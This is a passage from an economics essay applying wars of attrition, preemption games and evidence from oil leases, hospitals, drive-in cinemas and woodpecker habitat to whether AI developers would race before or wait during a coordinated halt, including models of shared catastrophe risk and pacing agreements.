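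Companies could legally cooperate by bidding jointly or by sharing the revenue from a common pool of oil. The government encouraged revenue sharing, but only 383 of the 2,255 leases came under such agreements. Hendricks and Porter suggest that companies interpreted the same seismic data differently and so could not agree on shares. Planning the drilling together might also have revealed their interpretations, which would have weakened them at the next auction. AI developers face a similar problem if comparing evidence of danger would reveal how they build or test their models.

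The comparison is weaker on what each side learns by waiting. A neighbour's well showed whether there was oil nearby. A rival's halt suggests at most that the rival has seen something worrying in its own tests, which does not show whether advanced AI is dangerous. Developers could share such results without anyone halting. That would remove one reason to wait, but whoever halted second would still gain a lead.

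### Waiting games in the laboratory

An experimenter can set each player's cost of waiting and then calculate how long each should hold out. *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008) reports such an experiment with 282 participants at the University of Mannheim, some of whom played a related auction for comparison. In the waiting game, two players competed for a prize of 100 points, worth half a euro. Each paid a fixed number of points per second until one pressed a button to give up. Players knew their own cost but only the range of the other's, which was 2.2 to 4.4 points per second in the main version.

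Hörisch and Kirchkamp's formula gives these limits for players who are neutral about risk:

| Cost per second | Longest time to hold out | Points spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5 seconds | 19 |
| 3.3 | 18 seconds | 61 |
| 2.5 | 65 seconds | 162 |

A player with low costs should be willing to spend more than the prize is worth, because points already spent are gone whether the player waits or quits. The player should consider only whether waiting another second is worth its cost.

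Players with higher costs gave up sooner, as the theory predicts, but on average players were willing to hold out for only about 82 per cent of the predicted time. The two sides together spent about 21 per cent less than predicted. Players behaved much the same whether they kept the same opponent for six rounds or changed opponents after each one, which counts against the idea that they were quietly cooperating. Their behaviour also did not move closer to the prediction over 24 rounds.

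In another version, players chose their limit in advance and the computer worked out the result at once. Their limits were about 8 per cent shorter than theory predicts, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. In theory the two versions are the same game. A dislike of risk could explain why people gave up early, but not why the effect was larger when they could watch their costs rise. Hörisch and Kirchkamp could not explain this difference.

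If visible costs make people give way sooner, AI developers may take longer to give way than the Mannheim players did. A developer sees its revenue every month but cannot see the expected harm from racing, at least until an accident makes it more obvious.

Another experiment found waiting times much closer to the theory. In *War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010), 190 people each played 20 rounds as the owner of a firm sharing a market with one rival. A firm earned 100 points a second while both stayed and 400 once it was alone, minus a private running cost. The round had a 1 per cent chance of ending each second.

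The higher-cost firm left first in 76 per cent of cases and the lower-cost firm in 18 per cent. In the rest, the round ended before either left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost firm left first almost every time. The median difference between actual and predicted leaving times was zero. These results come from the last ten rounds, when players had some experience, and include only rounds long enough for the predicted departure to occur.

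Oprea and colleagues also varied the chance of meeting a rival with no reason to leave. In half the sessions, costs ranged from 95 to 405, so fewer than 2 per cent of firms could make money while sharing the market. In the other half, costs ranged from 40 to 460, and about 14 per cent could. Players left sooner in the sessions with the wider range, as Fudenberg and Tirole's model predicts, because a rival that stayed was more likely to be one that would never leave.

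This supports the idea that a developer with a reputation for never halting can push a more flexible rival to halt first. The experiment did not test the danger that both sides might commit themselves to waiting, because its players had no board, investors or parliament to bind them.

Neither experiment found that people with private information systematically waited longer than the theory predicts. That is mildly encouraging, but the participants played for small sums, knew the range of their rival's costs and could be sure that a rival who left would not return. They also lost only points when a rival stayed. A government that fears military defeat might wait much longer.

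An experiment by Marc Bilodeau, Jason Childs and Stuart Mestelman gave a less encouraging result. Groups of three waited for one member to volunteer, and everyone's costs were known. In theory, a particular member of each group should have volunteered at once. Hörisch and Kirchkamp report that the groups waited substantially longer than predicted. According to Oprea and colleagues, the predicted person volunteered only 41 per cent of the time, not much more than the one in three expected by chance. Even if every AI developer published what it would lose by halting, the one with the least to lose might still wait for somebody else.

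## Racing ahead of an expected halt: preemption in theory and in markets

A waiting game starts once one side ought to give way, but developers who expect a halt also have choices to make before it begins. Without a halt, a developer that is two months behind may catch up by the summer. If both sides halt before then, it stays two months behind until the halt ends, while its rival keeps selling the better model. A lead is therefore worth most on the day a halt begins, so expecting a halt can push developers to work faster beforehand.

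### The price of getting there early

Suppose developers A and B will both halt at month 12, and being ahead on that date is worth 10, in the same invented units as before. Either can secure the lead with one very large training run, after which the other has no time to overtake it. Chips and methods improve every month, so a run at month t costs 12 − t, for a gain of 10 − (12 − t), or t − 2.

Without a rival, A would wait until month 12, incur no extra cost and keep the full 10. But if B expects A to wait that long, B can move at month 11 and get 9. A would then do better to move at month 10 and get 8, and so on. The undercutting stops at month 2, when the run costs as much as the lead is worth. One developer ends up ahead, but neither gains anything, because the cost of rushing cancels the whole value of the lead, as the cost of delay does in the war of attrition.

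The longer the developers expect the halt to last, the earlier they rush. The assumed value of a lead in the table is 1 for each month of the halt.

| Expected length of the halt | Value of being ahead | When the first developer moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | Month 9 |
| 6 months | 6 | Month 6 |
| 10 months | 10 | Month 2 |
| 12 months or more | 12 or more | At once |

The side that falls behind can also end up worse off than before, for instance if the rival's lead has military uses. If the lead is worth 10 to the side that has it and −2 to the other, moving first is worth 12 more than moving second, before subtracting the cost of the run. The rush then comes at month 0 and each side ends up with −2, so both would have been better off if nobody had proposed a halt.

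These figures may understate the waste, because they include the cost of a run only for the developer that secures the lead. If both developers started crash programmes at month 2, they would together spend 20 on a lead worth 10. The figures may also understate how early developers would move, because part of the cost of moving early is skipped safety work, and other people would bear some of the resulting risk. A developer that counted only its own share of the cost would move sooner.

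### Rivals that can respond

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) gives the standard account of this kind of contest. Two identical firms can each adopt a new technology once, and the cost of adopting it falls over time. A firm that adopts first on a given date earns one payoff, and its rival, which then follows at its own best time, earns another. The follower earns more while the technology is expensive, but later the leader does. The first adoption comes at the earliest date on which the two payoffs are equal, because if both firms planned to wait longer, each would want to adopt slightly before the other.

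The threat of preemption leaves both firms with the same profit, whichever moves first. Economists call this *rent equalisation*. Fudenberg and Tirole show that it holds for two firms but not always for three or more.

A few years earlier, in *On the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) had analyzed the same trade-off between beating a rival and waiting for a lower cost, but reached a different result. As Hoppe (2002) explains in the survey *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, both firms in Reinganum's model choose their adoption dates at the start and cannot change them. One firm adopts early and the other late, and the early one earns more. The later firm would like to preempt it, but learns its rival's date only after committing to its own.

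A numerical example shows how much depends on the ability to respond. Each firm earns 5 a year before either adopts. When only one has adopted, it earns 9 a year and its rival earns 3. Once both have adopted, each earns 6. Adoption costs 40 today, and the cost falls by about 18 per cent a year. The totals below are the present value of all future profits minus the cost of adoption, at an interest rate of about 10 per cent.

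| | First adoption | Second adoption | First mover's total | Second mover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ever adopts | Never | Never | 50 | 50 |
| Dates fixed in advance | Year 5.5 | Year 6.9 | 50.4 | 48.5 |
| Firms can respond, and one preempts | Year 1.1 | Year 6.9 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| Firms can respond, and both wait | Year 12.4 | Year 12.4 | 51.9 | 51.9 |

When the firms can respond to each other, both want to be the one that adopts in year 5.5. Each tries to adopt before the other, which brings the first adoption forward by more than four years. Each firm then gets 42.1, less than if the technology had never been invented.

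The last row is more hopeful. If both firms plan to wait until year 12.4, neither gains by adopting earlier, because its rival would follow in year 6.9 and it would get at most 50.4. Fudenberg and Tirole find that late joint adoption is an equilibrium when the gain from preemption is small enough. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, report that Fudenberg and Tirole also argue that firms would naturally settle on it when it is better for both. It can't happen in Reinganum's model, because a firm whose rival had committed to year 12.4 could adopt in year 5.5, have the advantage to itself for seven years and end up with about 57.

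Two AI developers could likewise hold back together, as long as each would notice the other's sprint and have time to respond. That protection disappears as a fixed halt date approaches. A developer that discovers a sprint six months before the halt can speed up too, but with six days left, the halt would cut off its response. In the example with months, neither side could respond once the other had secured the lead, so they had no stable way of waiting together.

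Doubt about a rival's abilities can slow the race to adopt a technology first. Hoppe describes a 1992 model by Kenneth Hendricks in which neither firm is sure that the other is able to innovate. The first adoption then comes later, and the firms keep part of the gain that rushing would destroy. Similarly, an AI developer that doubts whether its rival can afford a huge training run has less reason to start its own early, but it has more reason to do so if the rival boasts about its computing power.

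### Haste before the threshold and delay after it

Under a single pledge, two developers might race to be ahead when they reach the capability threshold, and then each wait for the other to halt. Park and Smith (2008), in *Caller Number Five and related timing games*, study a family of games that includes both the preemption game and the war of attrition. A player's reward depends on its place in the order of moves, and the best place may be first, last or somewhere in between, as in a radio contest won by the fifth caller. Play can shift between slow phases, in which players act gradually, and explosive ones, in which there is a real chance that someone acts at one particular instant. The players can't see each other's moves, so the games fit secret training runs better than public halts.

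With a pledge, haste and delay partly offset each other. Suppose developers expect a lead at month 12 to last only if the halt begins then, and to disappear soon otherwise. If they think the halt has an even chance of beginning on time, being ahead is worth 5 rather than 10, and they rush at month 7 instead of month 2. If they put the chance at 20 per cent, they rush at month 10. A pledge that nobody believes causes little haste, but it doesn't bring a halt. A believable joint halt on a fixed date carries the greatest risk of a rush beforehand, while a pair of sequential pledges mostly causes delay afterwards.

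The examples so far use a calendar date, but most pledges use a level of ability. The incentive to race then depends on who must stop when a model reaches that level. If everyone must halt as soon as any developer's model crosses the threshold, the first to cross is ahead by definition, and racing also brings the halt forward. If each developer may continue until its own model reaches the threshold, the leader must stop while the others catch up, so being early is worth much less.

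Uncertainty about a technology can also lead firms to wait rather than rush. In Hoppe's 2000 model, the first firm to adopt an innovation reveals whether it works. Suppose moving first costs 4 and brings in 12 if the innovation succeeds, while a firm that waits and follows nets 5 if the innovation succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the chance of success is p, the first mover expects 12p − 4 and the second mover 5p, so moving first is better only if p is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Hoppe finds that a fall in the chance of success from just above the critical level to just below it can make both firms better off, because they stop wasting the gain by rushing.

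High development costs can also favor waiting. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube studied firms that can enter a market early with a basic product or later with a better one. The firms race to enter first if development mainly takes time, but if every month of development also requires heavy spending, the second mover does better and both hold back. AI development is very expensive, and developers can learn from one another's successes, so both models suggest some reason to let a rival go first. But a second mover benefits only if it is allowed to act on what it has learned. A halt would prevent that, which makes moving first more attractive.

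When there are many developers, they may rush or delay together. *Rushes in Large Timing Games* finds that a sudden rush must occur whenever players in the middle of the order do better than those at either end. Halting might fit this pattern if the first company to halt lost customers and the last attracted public anger or strict regulation. A group of companies could then hold out for months and halt almost together. The paper distinguishes *fear*, where moving first is better than the average place in the order, from *greed*, where moving last is better than the average place. When greed dominates, everyone acts later than would be best for them.

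### Hospitals, newspapers and drive-in cinemas

These models show that a rush can happen, but measuring one is hard. A firm that adopts a technology early may be trying to beat a rival, or it may simply find the technology profitable.

Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, separated these motives for American hospitals buying magnetic resonance imaging scanners. The study used differences in hospitals' adoption dates, demand and competition to estimate what a scanner earned and cost, then simulated what hospitals would have done under other conditions. Competition substantially changed adoption dates and hospitals' earnings, mostly through *business stealing*, in which patients move from one hospital to another. Preemption, in which a hospital changes its own adoption date because of how its rivals will respond, accounted for a significant but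 small share of the change.

Takahashi's cinemas showed a similar pattern: rivalry explained most of the delay, and the contest to outlast a rival explained only a little. In both industries, firms mostly reacted to the customers they stood to gain or lose, rather than timing their moves to beat a rival. The comparison with AI has an important limit, however, because a hospital that lost the race for a scanner could buy one the following year. If a law had banned new scanners after a certain date, preemption would probably have mattered more.

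American newspapers offer a rougher test. Hoppe reports that David Genesove studied how daily papers adopted offset printing presses between 1964 and 1967. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press than papers elsewhere. This is consistent with papers buying presses partly to get ahead of a rival, but it would also fit ordinary business stealing, since a paper with no competitor has fewer readers to win.

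In *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, Gil, Houde and colleagues studied how drive-in cinemas spread across the United States between 1945 and 1957. They reasoned that opening early to keep others out makes sense only in mid-sized markets, because a small market has no room for a second drive-in and a large one will attract several whatever the first does. The data showed the pattern they expected, with extra early openings in mid-sized markets. In their simulations, strategic motives raised the number of early entrants in these markets by as much as 50 per cent, without changing how many drive-ins the markets eventually had.

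So drive-in owners hurried most where an early move could change who ended up in the market. By the same reasoning, a halt should cause the most haste among developers that are close together. A company a year ahead or behind would keep its position whether or not it hurried. The leading American AI companies are only months apart, so haste could help them. The drive-in market also resembled a halt in that it shut out latecomers, but the barrier was the size of the local audience, so no owner was racing against a date.

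An early lead does not always last. Golder and Tellis studied 50 markets and included pioneering companies that had failed, which earlier research had tended to leave out. Hoppe reports that almost half of the pioneers failed and that later entrants were more successful on average. Hoppe also surveys studies of medicines, which found that a later entrant can overtake the pioneer with a better product. During a halt, rivals could not build better models, so an early lead might be safer than it is in business generally.

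### A laboratory race

In a laboratory experiment, *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) gave the same 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, the same investment opportunity with and without rivals. Each student watched the investment's value fluctuate on a screen, with a tendency to rise, and could take it at any moment by pressing a key. The student then earned its current value minus a private cost between 50 and 80. The opportunity could also vanish at any time.

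Each student played ten rounds alone and then 25 against two rivals, where the first to invest got everything. The value of waiting was high for half of the students and lower for the other half.

| | Median value at which students invested |
|---|---|
| Alone, high value of waiting | About 87 |
| Alone, lower value of waiting | About 80 |
| With two rivals, either version | About 66 or 67 |

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) write in the published version that competition "drastically lowers" the value at which investment occurs. The student with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time, so the opportunity usually went to whoever could profit most from it.

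When students played alone, they waited longer in the version that gave them more reason to wait. With rivals, this difference disappeared, as the theory predicts. An AI developer with close rivals may similarly pay little attention to the benefits of waiting, such as better safety methods.

Students also acted sooner with practice. Across the 25 rounds with rivals, the typical profit margin they waited for fell from about 7 points to 4.4 in one version and from 7.8 to 2.7 in the other. These margins come from a trend fitted to rounds where the value rose high enough to reveal nearly everyone's choice. The most profitable fixed margin against the other students' actual choices was 7.5 points, so by the end most students were giving up profit by acting too soon.

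The experiment resembles a capability threshold in that nobody knew when the chance to act would end. But its winner took everything, whereas a developer slightly behind when a halt begins still has a valuable model. The students also could not see whether a rival had already invested, so they could not respond or hold back together. Both features would tend to make the race in the experiment more hurried than a real one.

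### Cutting the trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The evidence so far concerns rivals trying to beat each other, but a halt can also make a developer with no rival hurry, because it may keep whatever it finishes beforehand. In the example with months, a lone developer waited until month 12 because it knew the halt would start then. If the halt could begin at any time, with about a one-in-five chance each month, the same developer should move at about month 7. By then it stands to gain 5, and the risk of losing that gain outweighs the saving from waiting another month.

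American landowners have faced this choice under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The act makes it illegal to harm an endangered animal, and the government and the courts interpreted harm to include damage to its habitat. An owner whose land has suitable habitat but no endangered animals can still alter the land freely. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) studied the effect on the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines. Under guidelines issued in 1985, an owner had to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Leaving 200 acres of mature pine standing meant giving up timber worth $30,000 to $200,000.

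Lueck and Michael's model gives a simple rule. An owner should cut early if

chance of restriction × loss if restricted > cost of cutting early.

If a restriction on cutting timber would cost a landowner $100,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of applying, cutting early is worthwhile whenever it costs less than $10,000. A developer expecting a halt could make the same calculation, using the value of an unfinished model instead of the value of the timber.

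To test the rule, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina from 1984–85 and 1989–90. Owners had cut 385 of the plots between the two surveys. For each plot, they counted the known woodpecker colonies nearby as a measure of how likely the birds were to move in. Lueck and Michael controlled for the age, value and species of the trees, the quality of the site and the type of owner.

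| Colonies within 15 miles | Chance that the owner cut a 50-year-old stand |
|---|---|
| None | 44.1% |
| 7 | 44.3% |
| 171 | 50.9% |

Owners in the areas with the most woodpeckers also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than those in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think a few owners are more likely to have changed their plans drastically than all owners to have changed them slightly. One owner, Ben Cone, began cutting trees at 40 years instead of 80. Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting in the southern coastal plain destroyed enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies. The lowest figure is based on counts of colonies within five miles, where the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

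Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, another study of the same bird, supports the main result. Zhang found that landowners near known or suspected habitat were especially likely to cut their timber, and to cut all of it at once.

An increase of seven percentage points over about five years is gradual. Owners respond much faster after an announcement that a restriction is close. In 2006 the federal wildlife agency told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that it was looking for areas to designate as protected habitat. Landowners immediately began felling mature pines, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006). The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss*, a post on a legal blog, reported 368 timber-cutting permits since that February. Lueck and Michael give a more extreme case from the spring of 1999, when North Carolina's regulators proposed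 stricter rules on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much as they normally did in a year.

Lueck and Michael (2004), in *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, found early cutting to avoid woodpecker restrictions in data from the 1980s but little in data from the 1990s. By then the restrictions had become milder. A 1992 draft manual roughly halved the area an owner had to protect for each colony. From 1995, owners who agreed to look after the birds they already had could get a promise of no further restrictions. This promise probably reduced early cutting, although the researchers did not isolate its effect.

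They also found that cutting fell in national forests in the Pacific Northwest when the act protected the northern spotted owl there. The officials who ran those forests did not profit from the timber, and the companies that bought it did not control when it was cut, so neither was in a position to rush. An AI company, like a private landowner, controls its own pace and keeps the proceeds.

Of these cases, the rushes before a restriction are the most like a capability threshold. The landowners could see a restriction coming without knowing exactly when it would reach them, and it would not apply to trees they had already felled. Similarly, a developer could keep selling any model it had finished before a halt. The main difference is that the landowners were not competing for a lead, whereas a developer that finishes a stronger model just before a halt stays ahead of its rivals for as long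 as the halt lasts. AI developers would therefore hurry both to avoid the restriction and to gain a lead, as the nuclear powers did when they crowded in tests before the 1958 moratorium.

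## When disaster would strike both sides and a pause can be reversed

The classic timing games treat each move as final, and each side mostly bears only its own losses. But an AI developer can resume work after a halt, and it would also suffer from any catastrophe a rival caused. These two differences affect who should stop first and whether a promise to stop can last.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented the first formal model of an AI race. In it, rival teams chose how much safety to give up for speed. According to Roussel and colleagues, competition led the teams to skimp on safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress made disaster more likely. Each team chose only once, so none could slow down, watch its rival and speed up again.

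### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Writing soon after Amodei's September call to pace the frontier, they ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a halt) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year at full speed adds 1. The *frontier* is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A *safety threshold*, which represents the state of safety research or institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

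There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a *hazard*, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard can grow as the frontier gets further ahead of safety. Both existing and new models cause it, so a halt above the threshold leaves both firms exposed until safety catches up.

Until a disaster happens, each firm earns profit at the rate

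exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), with α greater than β.

A firm's profit grows at rate α from its own progress and shrinks at rate β from its rival's progress. If both firms advance at full speed, both profits grow at rate α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the *racing* strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the *pacing* strategy, when firms are level with each other, they race while they are below the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they halt until safety catches up. When one firm is behind, it races. The firm ahead may race for a while, but then it holds back until its rival draws level.

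### When pacing together pays more than racing together

Take two level firms on the threshold. If they pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. With a discount rate of r, each firm's future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) for every unit of current profit. If they race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a constant hazard λ reduces the value of the future just as extra discounting would. Racing is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth more if

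λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the two firms give up by slowing to the speed of safety. If the net gain from joint progress is 0.05 and safety advances at half speed, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, the firms prefer pacing once racing carries more than about a one-in-forty chance of disaster a year. The discount rate, here 0.10, affects the value of each future but cancels out of the comparison when the hazard is constant. For a hazard that rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

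The cutoff rises in proportion to the profits at stake. If joint progress raised profits at a rate of 0.5 a year rather than 0.05, the firms would race together until the hazard reached 0.25, which is a 22 per cent chance of disaster within a year. They would accept this risk because, in the model, they consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to others.

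### Racing only, both, or pacing only

Two firms that would both gain from pacing may still race. To see when, Fudenberg and Koh look for *Markov perfect equilibria*, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current positions of both firms and the safety threshold. They find two cutoffs:

- Pacing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β).
- Racing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at most (1 − g)α.

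The second cutoff is higher because it applies to a leader facing a rival that always races. If the leader slows down alone, it gives up its own growth, α, and the rival's progress reduces its profit whether or not it slows down. If α is 0.08 and β is 0.03, the cutoffs are 0.025 and 0.04.

| Hazard per year | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Equilibrium strategies | Longest halt worth making |
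|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.3 | 16.7 | Racing only | None |
| 0.03 | 13.3 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing | 1.2 years |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | Pacing only | 4.6 years |

The middle row is the assurance game with dates and speeds added. Public statements suggest that some developers think they are in this row or a lower one. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed. Their answers show that they consider the danger to be above the lower cutoff, but not whether they consider it to be above the upper one, where racing would stop being an equilibrium.

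The last column applies to firms that are level with each other and already above the threshold. They would give up growth during a halt while the danger continued, so halting is worthwhile only if safety will catch up soon enough. At a hazard of 0.03, they would halt if safety were no more than 1.2 years behind and keep racing otherwise. Even at 0.05, where pacing is the only equilibrium, two firms following the strategy would keep racing if safety were more than 4.6 years behind. If a pledge's capability threshold is set too high, its signatories could therefore no longer want to keep it by the time it takes effect.

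Being able to resume helps keep both firms pacing, because a firm that had halted for good could not threaten to race if its rival did. Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on past behaviour, such as pacing for as long as the other firm does and racing forever if it ever stops. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat is credible, and if the firms start level, it sustains permanent pacing whenever pacing together is worth more than racing together.

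Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, they would fall to 0.01 and 0.016. But the model's rate of safety progress is fixed, whatever the firms do. Anthropic has argued that a developer that stops alone loses its ability to do safety research. If halts slowed safety progress to 0.2 of full speed, the cutoffs would rise to 0.04 and 0.064, and pacing would be worthwhile only at higher levels of danger.

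### Why the leader waits for the follower

In the pacing strategy, the leader holds back while the follower races, which is almost the reverse of a pledge to halt second. The strategy works because the hazard depends only on the frontier, so a follower that is catching up adds no danger until it draws level. If the leader insisted that the follower halt first, the follower would sacrifice progress without making anyone safer.

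By waiting, the leader trades its lead for a safe future alongside a rival that will then keep to the same pace. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the lead and the hazard. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.03, a leader on the threshold will wait for a follower that is up to 2.6 years of full-speed work behind. A follower that far behind would take 5.2 years to catch up, because the leader keeps moving at half speed. At a hazard of 0.026, the leader will wait only if the gap is less than half a year. Above 0.04, it will wait regardless of the gap.

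The trade also fails if the follower won't slow down once it catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader holds back until its rival draws level, then has to race again because the rival never slows. The leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Even this 1.5 per cent loss is enough to make the leader refuse. So the leader needs good reason to believe that the follower will slow down later, though not proof that it has already halted.

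This assumes that the second-best model adds nothing to the danger. If a slightly weaker model could also cause a catastrophe, perhaps because its developer is careless, a leader that waited would leave part of the danger in place, and a follower's halt would have some value.

### If the decision were final

*Racing to Ruin*, which appeared two months before the pacing paper, keeps the shared disaster but makes stopping permanent. The hazard comes only from development and ends once both firms have stopped. Suppose the hazard rises as the technology advances, and α and β are still 0.08 and 0.03. A firm whose rival has stopped keeps going until the hazard reaches 0.08, because its growing profits outweigh the risk until then. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop when the hazard reaches 0.08. The first to stop can count on the other to follow, because the other no longer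 gains by continuing.

Two firms can stop without a pledge, but they stop late. If they could make a binding joint agreement, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.05, because neither would then be growing at the other's expense. If firms learn of a stop only after a long delay, each prefers to stop second, and the contest becomes a war of attrition again.

Tan (2025) reaches a much bleaker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which also models a decision that can't be reversed. Two states choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first deployment ends the game. Deployment costs I. With probability π it works and brings a prize V; otherwise there is a disaster and both states lose D. A state faces the same expected loss from disaster whichever side deploys first, so D cancels out when it compares deploying first with letting its rival do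 so. If the winner takes everything, each state wants to be first whenever V exceeds I/π.

With I = 10 and π = 0.8, a state deploys once the prize V reaches 12.5. But deployment is worth its risks only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 37.5 if D is 100 and 62.5 if D is 200. For any prize in between, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It grows as the disaster gets worse, because the prize at which a state deploys doesn't depend on D.

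The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway. In the suicide region, a state that expected its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too, since doing nothing is better than an expected loss. Tan examines a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. His states can't slow down for a while and see what the rival does next, as the leader can in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. If one deployment could decide the outcome, Tan's model would be the better guide to the last days of a race, and the pacing model to the years before.

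### One careful lab among three

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates what one developer's restraint achieves. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to research that makes models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' stakes, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, labs at full speed take 18 months to go from models that automate machine learning engineering to models that surpass human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way.

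Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the hazard for a lab to accept it. Under a rule binding all three labs, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough, because it would make up for the losses from waiting. A lab choosing alone would require 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds and doesn't want to lose ground in the contest for the prize. The labs therefore use half their computing power for capability research. The rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut this share to 0.06 per cent, lengthen the 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

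If only one lab adopts the 0.06 per cent research share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction expected if all three labs adopted that share. The proportion is similar for a milder cut. A lab that cuts its share to 10 per cent alone achieves 30 per cent of the reduction that all three would achieve by doing the same.

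Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would greatly benefit the public, but the lab that made the cut would be worse off. Gan's payoff formula gives the following expected values for one lab, relative to the business it would keep even if it lost the prize.

| What the labs do | Value to this lab |
|---|---|
| It races at 50 per cent while the others keep to the common rule | 2.2 |
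| All three keep to the common rule | 1.6 |
| All three race | 0.48 |
| It restrains itself alone and the others respond | 0.38 |

The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. The careful lab's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty, while the value to each of its rivals doubles, from 0.48 to about 1.0. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

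Gan's model does not support so strong a conclusion about conditional pledges. Each lab in the model chooses one research share for the whole period, so none can slow down on condition that the others do, or speed up again if they don't. The 27 per cent figure measures what an *unconditional* promise by one lab would achieve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and a high enough hazard makes pacing stable.

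Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight but does not limit their speed. In the model, labs that become safer also race harder. If every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the racing labs would increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent.

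### States that might stop out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful about governments. Their four strategic worlds depend on C, the cost of losing control of AI measured against the value of winning the race safely. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and 0.15 is the risk of catastrophe from racing. P is the state's chance of winning if both sides behave alike, and σ measures technological uncertainty, which makes a small lead less decisive. A similar formula covers a state that pauses while its rival races. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds for C:

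| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty (σ) | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

These thresholds are not high for anyone who takes human extinction seriously. In the first row, a state would join a mutual pause if losing control were 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

The leader's threshold for pausing is even lower. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, under the first row's conditions, it pauses even against a racing rival once C reaches about 1.0, while the follower won't join a mutual pause until C reaches 3.7. Between these values, the leader holds back and the follower races, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. Their follower catches up and slows down, however, whereas here it may win the race and take the prize.

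The results for a state pausing alone depend on a generous definition of a pause. In this model, a pausing state still develops AI, but with maximum safety, and can still win. In the first row, it beats an evenly matched racing rival 18 per cent of the time. If pausing meant a real halt with no chance of winning, racing would always be the better reply to a racing rival, as it is in Abraham and colleagues' model, but the argument for a mutual pause would still hold.

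Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. These show growing concern, but founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a race, so the institutes are weak evidence that any government has reached even the lower threshold.

### Testing the assumptions

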